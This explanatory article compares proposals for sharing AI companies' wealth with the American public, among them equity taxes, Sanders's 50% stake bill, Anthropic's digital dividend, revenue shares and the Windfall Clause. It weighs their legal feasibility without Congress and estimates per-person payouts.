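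OpenAI's shareholders have a stake in whether its rivals also give up equity, because they would bear the whole cost if OpenAI alone gave up 5% of itself.

To invest in other industries, the managers would have to sell some of the donated shares or find money elsewhere. Suppose they receive AI shares worth $100 and sell half to buy shares in railways and food companies, which then hold their value. If AI shares lose half their value, the fund falls to $75 instead of $50. But if AI shares double, it reaches only $150 instead of $200.

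Citizens would receive the fund's returns as direct payments, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Shares normally carry votes, so the fund's managers could help choose directors and approve mergers, unless the companies donated non-voting shares. A 5% stake would rarely be enough to decide a vote.

Altman's March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* had made a more demanding proposal, an "American Equity Fund" paid for by two yearly taxes. Every company above a certain valuation, whether or not it worked on AI, would hand over shares worth 2.5% of its market value. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Each year, all citizens over 18 would receive dollars and company shares in their own accounts.

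Under a yearly tax of this kind, the public would own about 22% of each taxed company after ten years and half of it after about 27, if nobody sold shares and the companies issued no others. Altman's 2021 proposal was for a law requiring all large companies to give up shares every year, whereas the talks that unnamed people described in 2026 were about AI companies volunteering a few per cent once.

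The April paper is also less definite than the essay. Altman told Axios that it was a starting point, not a prescription, The Next Web reported. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June, and in August it gave grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop the ideas, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The lack of detail makes the fund hard to judge, because the description would fit both a fund that starts with 1% of two companies and one that starts with 5% of ten.

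### A tax that companies pay in shares

Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis, propose a mandatory contribution instead of a voluntary gift. Their opinion article for The Hill, *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes a new tax that "systemically important" AI firms would pay in stock. Regulators use the same phrase for banks whose failure would damage the whole economy. The plan comes from their longer academic paper, "Sharing the Algorithm", which they discussed in *Taxing Generative AI*, an episode of the podcast Tax Notes Talk.

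The companies would pay the tax by issuing new shares to a public trust similar to a sovereign wealth fund, as LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* explains. If a company has 95 shares and issues five more to the trust, the public owns 5% of it. The company spends no cash, so one that has never made a profit can pay the tax as easily as a rich one. The cost falls on the existing owners, whose stake shrinks from 100% to 95%.

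Collecting a tax like this doesn't require agreeing on what the company is worth, because five shares in every hundred are 5% of the company whether each share would sell for $1 or $1,000. A valuation is needed later, when the trust sells shares or officials work out how much it can afford to spend.

Taxes in goods instead of money are unusual but not new. Maryland once required oyster packers to give the state a tenth of their empty shells, which it used to restore the oyster beds. The Supreme Court upheld the levy in 1929, and LPE Project cites the case as a precedent. It suits the professors' argument because they think the AI companies, like the packers, have used up something that belonged to everyone, in this case the writing, pictures and other data that AI models learned from.

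Bearer-Friend told Reuters in June that the tax would not give the government a controlling stake. He bases this on the size of the holding. An extract in TaxProf Blog's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (2026) describes "fractional ownership" alongside private investors, with a publicly managed trust holding the shares. The private investors can outvote the trust as long as they keep most of the votes.

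But the professors do want the public to have some influence. In the same extract, the shares would carry "limited governance powers" so that the trust could raise the public interest in company decisions. A trust with 5% of the votes could do this and lose every time, while one with 30% would often win because many small shareholders never vote. Bearer-Friend's assurance that the public would own a fraction of a company without controlling it therefore depends on a low tax rate. That assurance would be hard to apply to Sanders's 50% stake, which the essay published by LPE Project uses to show how much money a tax in shares could raise.

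The essay also lists ways to make money from the shares. The trust could collect dividends, regularly sell some of its shares, or trade financial contracts based on them, and the government could borrow more cheaply with such a large asset behind it. Much of this money would help the government's general budget. Unless Congress also ordered a payment to every citizen, people might receive their part as public services or lower taxes.

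### Half of every large AI company

Sanders proposes the same kind of tax at a rate of 50%. In the Senate on 1 June, he said he would tax the largest AI companies' stock rather than their profits because he considered the stock far more valuable, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. He released the text of the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June.

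The tax is due once. A company that pays it by creating new shares has to issue as many as it already has, so that the fund owns half of the company without paying for it. If a company with 100 shares issued only 50 more, the fund would own a third. The existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

Accounts of the bill differ on which companies it covers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual AI revenue, while Broadband Breakfast puts it at $200 million in annual gross receipts for any company engaged in AI activities. Only Broadband Breakfast's version would cover a supermarket chain with billions in sales and a small AI unit.

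Either way, the threshold is low, at less than half of one per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. *An End to AI Competition*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, predicts that the tax would reach well beyond the leading firms. The tax would also apply in full as soon as a company crossed the threshold, so a company with $201 million in sales would owe half of its shares, while one with $199 million would owe none.

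The bill covers companies in AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics, according to its summary as reported in PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. A chip designer or cloud provider could therefore owe shares even if it had never trained a model.

Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, companies such as Google that combine AI with older businesses would have to separate the two, and the public would get half of the AI part only. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, calls this breaking up the businesses. The separation would be hard at Google, whose advertising business already relies on AI. Google's managers would have a strong incentive to put as much of the company as possible in the untaxed, non-AI part.

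Sanders's plan also accounts for dilution, the shrinking of the public's percentage when a company sells new shares. Axios reports that a company would have to give the fund half of any additional shares, including those issued to pay employees. This would keep the public's stake at 50% but make raising money expensive.

Take a company worth $2,000 with 200 shares, half of them in the fund, that needs $500 from new investors. Normally it would sell 50 new shares at $10 each. Under the bill it has to give the fund one new share for each one it sells, and investors will pay less per share because they know this. The company ends up issuing about 133 shares, selling half of them at $7.50 and giving the other half to the fund:

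| | Before raising $500 | After an ordinary sale | After a sale under Sanders's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a share | $10 | $10 | $7.50 |
| Value of the original private owners' shares | $1,000 | $1,000 | $750 |
| Value of the fund's shares | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| Part of the company that the fund owns | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The founders and early investors lose a quarter of what they had left after the original tax. A profitable company could avoid this by paying for its expansion from earnings, but a company that relies on new investors to cover its losses, as OpenAI does, would face it again at every funding round.

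An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the commission could vote down plans that would harm Americans and press the companies to act in the public interest. Before the text came out, Fortune reported that Sanders also wanted public representatives to have as many board seats as the other shareholders.

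Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* says the commission would control half of the votes. If ordinary decisions need a majority of all votes, the commission could block any decision but would need the support of at least one private shareholder to pass one. For example, it could prevent a company from replacing its directors, but it couldn't elect its own without that support. Half of a company's shares also may not carry half of its votes. Zuckerberg's special shares in Meta carry ten votes each, so the fund would need shares of the same kind to match him.

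The fund would distribute 5% of its value among citizens as a dividend each year, which Sanders estimates would initially be more than $1,000 each. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would also pay for social priorities such as education, health care and housing.

The fund promises to pay out 5% a year, but the companies would not have to pay 5% into it. If they paid no dividends, the commission would have to sell about a twentieth of its shares every year to raise the cash. After the first sale it would own 47.5% of each company and lose its guaranteed veto. After ten years it would own about 30%. The essay on LPE Project argues that a stake this large would allow regular sales without diluting the fund's influence. That is plausible for a while, since a 30% shareholder is still powerful, but the commission could not sell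 shares every year and keep half of the votes.

Sanders's press release says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. But the fund would own half of the companies, so the yearly payment would fall too.

Sanders's bill is the most complete of the designs, but Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and Fortune reported that it had no official cosponsors when he released it. The administration's version, as described so far, is much milder. Tom's Hardware reports that Vance said Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies, but that Vance preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. Pre-distribution means giving people assets early, so that they share in later growth as owners.

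### A cash tax held in reserve

Anthropic also prefers to start with assets, and its digital dividend would come much later, if at all. Its economic policy framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), sorts proposals into three tiers, mainly by the unemployment rate. The first applies at about 5%, when the headline numbers look normal, and the second at about 10%, as in a bad recession. The third begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks.

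The digital dividend appears only in the third tier, in a list of possible revenue sources that also includes a higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes, and levies on AI use. The framework describes the dividend as "scalable" and funded by taxes on the digital sector, but gives no rate. The company writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for such a severe case.

It isn't clear how high unemployment would have to rise to trigger the digital dividend. The framework refers to levels "never before sustained". American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, but the highest monthly figure since the Second World War was 14.8%, in April 2020. A year at 16% might count, because the 2020 peak lasted only weeks, or it might not, because unemployment was higher for longer in the 1930s. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of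 national income, which leaves room for judgement. Even so, conditions in 2026 would not have triggered a dividend under the framework.

Who would pay is also unclear. Reuters described a tax on the AI industry, but the framework's "digital sector" sounds broader and could include online shops, advertising platforms and video services. If it did, companies that only use AI, or hardly use it, would help pay for the harm from job losses that others caused, and AI developers would pay less.

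The government would collect the tax in cash, so it would hold no shares and have no shareholder votes. Amodei describes something similar in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework. He writes that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need.

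For now, Anthropic supports something closer to what Bessent reportedly wanted. The government already opens investment accounts for newborns. The first tier of Anthropic's framework would extend these accounts to young adults starting work and people in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or move. The framework suggests that shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts, though supporting this policy does not amount to Anthropic offering its own shares.

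The framework acknowledges that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for a job that somebody loses soon. Anthropic therefore puts them in the first tier, since money deposited before unemployment rises has longer to grow.

### A share of sales

The plan in the September reports was incomplete, but simpler than any of these. AI companies would pay part of their revenues to the Treasury, presumably in cash and perhaps every quarter. The Treasury could send the money straight out as cheques or put it in a fund.

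A revenue share would not require an estimate of a company's present or future value, because it is based on sales, which the company already totals for its accounts and tax return. The company's owners would stay the same, so the government would get no voting rights, board seat or veto over products. This might appeal to Republicans who dislike government ownership.

A tax on AI revenue would immediately raise money from companies that pay little tax. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable overall and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The paper lists a tax on AI revenue as number 16 and public ownership as number 24.

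A revenue share is based on sales before costs, so it takes a larger fraction of profit from companies with thin margins. That fraction equals the revenue share's rate divided by the company's profit margin, the part of each dollar of sales left after costs. A 5% revenue share takes a tenth of the profit of a company that keeps 50 cents of every dollar, and half the profit of one that keeps 10 cents. Nvidia kept about 56 cents of every dollar in its 2025 financial year, so it would lose less than a tenth of its profit, but a small firm that resells other companies' AI models could go out of business.

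Resellers would also suffer because the same service would be taxed each time it was sold. Suppose a coding-tool company buys $100 of AI services from a developer and sells them to its customers for $110, leaving $10 for wages and all other costs. At a 5 percent rate, the developer owes $5 on its sale and the tool company owes $5.50 on its own, more than half of the $10. The government collects $10.50 in total, compared with $5.50 if the developer had sold the same service directly for $110. A revenue share therefore rewards large companies for doing everything themselves, unless the law lets each seller subtract the tax its suppliers have already paid or charges only the companies that develop the models.

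Economists and politicians have already argued about taxing gross revenue, because several countries have digital services taxes (DSTs), which charge large technology companies a percentage of their local revenue. France's is 3%. American politicians of both parties dislike these taxes. Michel's *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus* discusses a House resolution against them, led by Ron Estes, a Republican, and Suzan DelBene, a Democrat. One of its principles is that governments should tax net income, not gross revenue. Members of Congress who signed it would find it awkward to vote for an American tax on gross AI revenue.

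Congress could protect companies with thin margins by exempting the first few hundred million dollars of sales, which would spare small resellers and still reach the largest developers. Capping the payment at, say, a quarter of profit would work less well, because OpenAI, the company people most associate with the AI boom, has no profit and would pay nothing.

The harder problem is deciding which revenue counts. If Microsoft sells a word processor, email and an AI assistant in one subscription, someone has to decide how much of the price is for the AI. Accountants and tax officials would face this problem every quarter under a revenue share, while Sanders's plan has a similar problem only once, when it splits companies up. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) thinks Congress should at least strengthen the ordinary taxes on corporate and personal income, which would apply whatever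 a company called its products.

A token tax would charge a fixed amount per token instead of a percentage of revenue. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, and developers commonly bill by the token. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Amodei and Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, have both proposed one. When token prices fall, a company owes less per token under a revenue share, but a fixed charge becomes a larger part of the price.

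Other proposals would tax sales at a different point in the AI supply chain or spend the money differently. In August, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a tax on the gross receipts of American data centre operators, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. He wanted the money to go first to people hurt by economic change, so someone with a secure job might get nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource* proposes a tax on businesses that earn revenue from AI models, combined with a national wealth fund. The public would own investments bought with the tax revenue, and the government wouldn't take any shares from the companies.

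The idea of charging AI companies and paying Americans goes back at least to 2023. *The AI Dividend* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023) proposed that big technology companies pay a fee for generative AI whenever it used data from people who had not explicitly signed over their rights. The public would receive the money as payment for its data. Under that reasoning, a company that trained a model only on licensed material would owe nothing, however much it sold.

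Set side by side, the five main designs look like this:

| | Who pays | In what form | Who holds it | Who votes | How citizens are paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | AI companies, in part | Probably donated shares | A national fund | The fund's managers, if the shares carry votes | Returns from the fund |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz's tax | The most important AI firms | New shares | A public trust | The trust, with limited powers | Possibly through the government's budget |
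| Sanders's bill | Companies above $200 million in sales | Half of their shares, once | A sovereign wealth fund | A seven-member commission | 5% of the fund's value each year |
| Anthropic's digital dividend | The digital sector | Cash | The government, briefly | Nobody | Cash, after extreme job losses |
| Revenue share | AI companies | A percentage of sales | The government or a fund | Nobody | Cheques or returns from a fund |

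### Waiting for exceptional profits

Two further proposals would exempt ordinary companies and share only unusually large gains. Kim, the South Korean policy chief, suggested his "citizen dividend" in a social media post in May 2026. According to 鲍, Kim wrote that South Korea could be the first country to return the excess profits of the AI age to its people.

Korean shares fell by as much as 5% after his suggestion, and officials quickly explained that he did not mean a windfall tax on companies, according to Wallstreetcn headlines at the time. Without a special tax on chipmakers, the most likely source of funding was the extra revenue from ordinary taxes on their higher profits. The government would own no shares in the companies and have no shareholder vote, and the dividend would depend on how long the chip boom lasted.

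The older proposal is *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues. Under it, AI companies would make a legally binding promise, in advance, to give away part of any extreme profits. In the paper's example, a company owes nothing until its yearly profit passes 0.1% of the world's economic output, which is now a little over $100 billion. It then gives away 1% of profit above that line, rising to 20% of profit above 1% of world output and 50% of profit above 10%.

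A company might sign such a promise early because it would probably never have to pay and would earn some goodwill by signing. Its owners would keep all their shares and votes. The money would be for humanity in general, so Americans would have no special claim to it. OpenAI would owe nothing, because it is projected to lose money in 2026.

Anthropic's digital dividend would also be paid only after an extreme event, but that event is mass job loss from AI rather than enormous profits. It would not be paid if AI made a few companies enormously rich while most people kept their jobs, though the Windfall Clause would pay out. If AI put millions of people out of work while competition between developers kept profits low, only the digital dividend would be due, and the government would have to raise the money from an industry with little profit to tax.

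## Could the president do this without Congress?

Under current law, the president could do only part of this without Congress. Trump's administration has found ways to get money or shares from the companies without a new law, though courts have yet to rule on them. Paying the public normally requires a vote of Congress, whoever supplied the money.

### A gift of shares or cash

A company can offer the government a gift, but a federal agency can keep it only if a statute allows that. Without this rule, agencies could raise money from donors and spend it on things Congress had refused to fund.

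An existing statute lets the Treasury accept shares and similar property given to reduce the national debt. The Treasury must sell them and put the proceeds towards the debt, so it could not send the money to the public. If OpenAI handed over the 5% stake it reportedly offered in July, selling it could pay off about 0.1% of the debt.

Other statutes let the Treasury and the Commerce Department accept gifts that help with their work. The administration could argue that running a public dividend is part of that work, but the argument would be weak because neither department has that job until Congress creates it.

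Directors who gave away 5% of their company for nothing could also expect shareholders to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic have some protection because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Directors of ordinary corporations such as Google, Meta and Nvidia can make reasonable charitable donations, but they would find it hard to defend a gift this large unless the company got something in return.

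### Shares in return for grants

The government got its 9.9% stake in Intel by changing the terms of money it had already promised. Intel announced on 22 August 2025 that the government had agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, which was below the market price. Of that money, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law meant to bring chipmaking back to the United States. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme for making secure chips for the Defense Department.

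The government has no seat on Intel's board and must vote with the board on most questions. It also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, for another 5% of the company at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only within five years and if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. The deal also cancelled a requirement that Intel share some profits with the government under an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

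Lawyers disagree about whether the power to give grants includes the power to ask for shares in return. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows this, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* argues that the act authorised only grants. When Congress rescued the banks in 2008, by contrast, it explicitly allowed the government to invest.

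LPE Project also points to an amendment that Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed while Congress was considering the CHIPS Act. The amendment would have required equity stakes of this kind, but Congress did not adopt it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Congress may have been willing to allow such stakes without requiring them.

Laura Taylor-Kale, who was an assistant secretary of defence under Biden, has broader doubts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, she counts about 30 deals in which the administration took stakes in companies. She writes that Congress has given only a handful of agencies the power to hold shares, and she doesn't name the Commerce Department among them. She doesn't object to public stakes in principle, but she wants Congress to write rules for them. In July 2026 Congress was considering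 whether to add an express power to take stakes to the Defense Production Act, which was due for renewal by 30 September.

A court may soon rule on the Intel deal. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors and Lutnick in March 2026. He claims they made an unlawful contract under government threats and gave away $11 billion of stock for no meaningful return, according to *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (The D&O Diary, 2026). *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved the case from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April. A judge is due to hear it on 10 December, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026).

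The court papers also show that a company may have little choice in a nominally voluntary deal. According to TechSpot, the administration had frozen most of Intel's grants, and Trump had publicly demanded that its chief executive resign. A Commerce Department lawyer then told the company that its board could refuse the offer but that rejection "will have consequences" he couldn't predict. The board approved the terms even though it found them unattractive. Intel's lawyers respond that the board negotiated better terms, including immediate release of the grants.

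If OpenAI gave up 5% of its equity while it needed the White House's approval to release its models, an unhappy shareholder could make much the same complaint as Paisner.

The Intel stake has done well, though not steadily. According to Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, it was worth about $61 billion at the record close on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. At the end of November it was worth close to $25 billion, nearly three times what the government had paid, but the gain has not led to a payment to citizens.

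It would be hard to repeat the method with OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither is waiting for billions of dollars in federal grants. The administration could offer new grants, but only with money that Congress had approved for a suitable purpose. In May 2026 the government said it would take $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing companies in exchange for grants, as Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, notes on TaxProf Blog.

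### A share of sales in return for a licence

The closest precedent for the revenue share in the September reports is a deal that Nvidia and AMD made with the government in August 2025. The government had blocked the sale to China of two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. It then agreed to license the sales if the companies handed over 15% of the revenue.

The main objection is that the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The ban binds Congress as well as the president, so a new statute would not solve the problem. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour tax on exports because exporters paid according to the value of their cargo instead of the services they used. A charge of 15% of sales looks very similar. A second objection is that the Export Control Reform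 Act of 2018 forbids fees for export licence applications.

The administration's best reply is that the companies agreed to pay, so it imposed nothing. Critics answer that the government can't make a licence conditional on a payment the Constitution forbids it to take. No court has settled whether that applies to this deal, and the companies with the best claim to sue had more to gain from the licences than from a lawsuit.

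*Monetizing Executive Discretion* (Forster and Michel, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the wider practice as turning the president's discretion into a "monetizable asset for the Treasury", since companies pay because an official has the power to refuse them.

The 15% arrangement was vague from the start. The Commerce Department did not respond to questions about how it would collect the payments or where they would go, according to Deccan Herald's *How US President Donald Trump made himself commander in chief*. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it.

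In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the sales. The following month the administration turned this payment into a 25% import tariff. The chips come from factories in Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so the government can collect the money when they arrive instead of when they leave. That avoids the wording of the ban on export charges, though a challenger could argue that the tariff is still a charge on exports.

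This method would reach only part of an AI developer's revenue. Anthropic doesn't need an export licence to sell Claude to a law firm in Ohio, so the government has no licence to offer in exchange for a share of that sale. When the government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June, it could then offer licences for a share of foreign sales. But it is unclear whether online access to a model counts as an exported "article".

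### A tax or a seizure?

If the companies refuse to pay, only Congress can make them. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump could not use an emergency-powers law to impose tariffs, because the power to tax belongs to Congress unless Congress clearly delegates it. No existing law appears to let a president tax AI revenue.

A cash tax on that revenue would be on fairly firm constitutional ground once Congress had passed it, leaving aside exports. Lawyers disagree much more about a compulsory transfer of shares, as in Sanders's bill. The bill calls this transfer a tax, but American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* objects that it is a mandated handover of equity, not a traditional tax. If the bill becomes law, the companies or their shareholders may challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential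 Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

Whether the transfer counts as a tax or a taking matters because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but not to compensate people for their taxes. If a court ruled the transfer a taking, the government would owe the owners roughly what the shares were worth, and the public would gain nothing.

The owners' best precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the government could have cost the growers just as much by limiting how many raisins they sold.

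The government's lawyers in that case relied on the Maryland oyster-shell levy that supporters of a tax in shares now cite. The Court rejected the comparison because wild oysters had belonged to the state, whereas the growers had produced the raisins by their own work. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's claim that AI companies built their models from the public's data therefore matters legally as well as morally, because a judge who accepted it would have slightly more reason to treat AI shares like the oysters. But much of that data belongs to particular writers, artists and publishers, and a state has a much weaker claim to it than Maryland had to its oyster beds.

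Supporters have better arguments than the one based on the oyster case. In the raisin case, the growers already owned the raisins, while an AI company would create new shares to pay the tax and its existing owners would keep all of theirs. Courts also rarely treat a tax as a taking just because the rate is high.

Avi-Yonah also recalls the economist Dean Baker's argument that the corporate income tax already makes the government something like a 21% partner in every company, because it takes that share of profits and lets companies use losses to reduce later tax bills. Congress could therefore take 21% of the shares instead of the tax without changing much economically. That is a good economic argument, but the raisin growers won even though a different rule could have had the same economic effect.

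A court could also accept that the transfer is a tax and still strike it down. The Constitution requires each state's share of a "direct" tax, such as a tax on owning property, to match its share of the population. No AI tax could meet that requirement. Companies in California, which has about 12% of the country's people, could owe no more than about 12% of the tax, even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all have their headquarters there.

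Income taxes and taxes on carrying out a business activity are exempt from this rule. Sanders's lawyers would probably argue that the bill taxes the business of selling AI, not the ownership of the company. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court avoided deciding how far Congress can tax wealth, so the outcome is hard to predict.

A smaller, procedural problem is that bills to raise revenue must begin in the House of Representatives, and Sanders introduced his in the Senate. Senators have often got round this rule by putting their text into a bill that the House has already passed.

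### Taking money out of the Treasury

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it promptly in the Treasury. Under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, nobody may withdraw that money unless Congress has passed a law permitting the spending. So even if the companies paid, the administration couldn't collect 5% of OpenAI's sales in a separate account and send cheques from it unless Congress had created that account and specified what the money was for.

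The pandemic cheques of 2020 and 2021 followed these rules. Congress passed a law for each of the three rounds, including the first, whose cheques bore Trump's name.

Shares are not money, so an agency can hold them without breaking the deposit rule. But it has to deposit any cash from selling them in the Treasury. The administration would also need authorization from Congress to give citizens the shares themselves, because the Constitution puts Congress in charge of disposing of federal property.

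The same rules would apply to a public wealth fund. On 3 February 2025 Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to produce a plan for one within 90 days and to consider whether it would need legislation. The deadline passed in May 2025 without a fund, and officials reportedly dropped the idea. The Congressional Research Service found that, by July 2026, the White House had released no details of the later talks about AI stakes.

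A president can sometimes use money that Congress has already approved for a similar purpose. In December 2025 Trump announced a "Warrior Dividend" of $1,776 for about 1.45 million members of the armed forces. The money came from a fund that Congress had approved that summer for military housing allowances. No comparable fund exists for sending cheques to every citizen.

It is less clear who could stop a president who ignored these limits. Ordinary taxpayers usually can't sue over federal spending because courts consider their individual loss too small and too widely shared. The House or the Senate might try, but judges have disagreed about when either chamber can sue the president over spending. The most immediate obstacle may be that government officials who certify an illegal payment can be personally liable to repay it, so few would want to approve a national dividend.

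### The $2,000 tariff dividend

Trump has already promised a national payment from a new source of federal money. On 9 November 2025, he wrote on social media that everyone except people with high incomes would receive a dividend of at least $2,000 from tariffs. Unlike the money for an AI dividend, the tariff revenue was already coming in, but paying it out still required Congress's approval.

A week later, Bessent conceded in a television interview that the payments would need legislation. He had earlier suggested that the $2,000 might come as tax cuts, some of which Congress had already passed. In January 2026 Trump said he didn't think he would have to go through Congress, but did not explain which law would let him avoid it.

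Customs duties would not have covered the payments either. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, estimated that the payments would cost about $600 billion if they followed the rules of the pandemic cheques. That is roughly three times what customs duties raised in the 2025 financial year. After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February, importers also claimed refunds for what they had paid.

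Americans had still not received the $2,000 in September 2026, when Trump instead promised them $5,000 if Republicans won both chambers of Congress. The condition makes some legal sense, because he would need their votes to pay it.

Trump's Treasury secretary thought the tariff dividend needed approval from Congress, even though the government had already collected the tariffs. The dividend is an imperfect test of the law, because it failed partly for lack of money and no court ruled on whether Trump could have paid it alone. Paying out an AI revenue share that had gone to the Treasury would need the same approval.

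### Payments that bypass the Treasury

If OpenAI sent every American $10 itself, the Appropriations Clause would not apply, because the money would never belong to the government. The payments near data centres that Trump suggested on 29 September could work the same way. A national version would be harder to organise because OpenAI has no list of all citizens and their bank details. The tax agency has the closest thing to one, but it generally can't share taxpayers' information unless a law allows it.

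The administration would also have to be careful about how much it controlled the payments. In a 1980 opinion on legal settlements, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that officials can't escape the deposit rule by telling a company to pay somebody else. If the government could have taken the money itself and still decides where it goes, the law treats the government as having received it. Voluntary payments from a company to citizens probably wouldn't break the rule, but if an official made them a condition of a licence, a court might decide that the money belonged in the Treasury.

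Trump Accounts avoid most of these problems because Congress has already approved them. The 2025 law that created them lets a charity give money to all eligible children or to a large group, such as those born in certain years or living in certain states. The Treasury then divides the gift equally among their accounts. Michael and Susan Dell's gift is meant to provide $250 each to 25 million children, most of them too old for the government's $1,000 deposit. AI companies could do something similar through a charitable foundation without a new law.

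But they probably couldn't put their own shares into the accounts. While the owner is a child, the law allows only low-cost funds that track a broad index of mostly American companies, and not funds that cover a single industry. A foundation that received OpenAI shares would have to sell them and pass on the cash. The children would then own a small piece of the whole stock market, with OpenAI as one company among hundreds, if it were included at all. This differs from the partnership with AI companies that Trump described on Air Force One.

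## How much money would each person get?

Based on company figures available in autumn 2026, most of the designs would pay each American less than $40 a year. Only Sanders's bill would pay close to $1,000, and to do so it would have to take a 50% stake in companies much larger than OpenAI and Anthropic.

*You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) cites Census Bureau counts of 269.8 million adults and about 72 million children, or roughly 342 million residents. Split equally among them, each billion dollars comes to about $2.92 a person. The sums below leave out administrative costs and any tax on the payments.

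### A share of revenue

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $40 billion, but warned that OpenAI and Anthropic may not calculate the figure in the same way. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Anthropic's reached $80 billion at the end of October, up from $65 billion in July. The combined total is about $120 billion, which is probably a little low because the OpenAI figure is older.

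| Share of revenue | Raised per year | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 billion | $3.51 |
| 3% | $3.6 billion | $10.53 |
| 5% | $6 billion | $17.54 |
| 10% | $12 billion | $35.09 |

Two of these rates come from actual proposals. The AI Daily Brief reports that Amodei suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use in 2025, and that Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo argued in April 2026 for a 10% surcharge on token charges. Weinberg wanted to reserve the money for displaced workers, which would make each payment much larger. If $12 billion were shared among a million people who had lost their jobs, each would get $12,000.

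Annualised revenue also overstates the past sales of a company growing this fast. Anthropic's actual sales in the first nine months of 2026 were $33.2 billion, and 5% of that is less than $5 a person.

A dividend of $1,000 for everyone would cost $342 billion a year. If 10% of AI companies' sales funded it, those sales would have to reach $3.4 trillion a year, about 28 times what OpenAI and Anthropic sell now. Anthropic has grown quickly from annualised revenue of $9 billion at the end of 2025, so enormous further growth is possible. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's amended filing for its stock offering, that quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Lower prices and discounts reduced third-quarter sales by about $600 million.

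Higher sales might not leave much to share either. Dean Baker, an economist skeptical of the AI business, roughly estimates in *The AI Economics Don't Add Up* (2026) that the AI giants need $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year to cover their costs. If he is right, a 10% share of $1.5 trillion in sales would pay each person about $439 and leave the companies $150 billion short of breaking even.

### What Anthropic could afford

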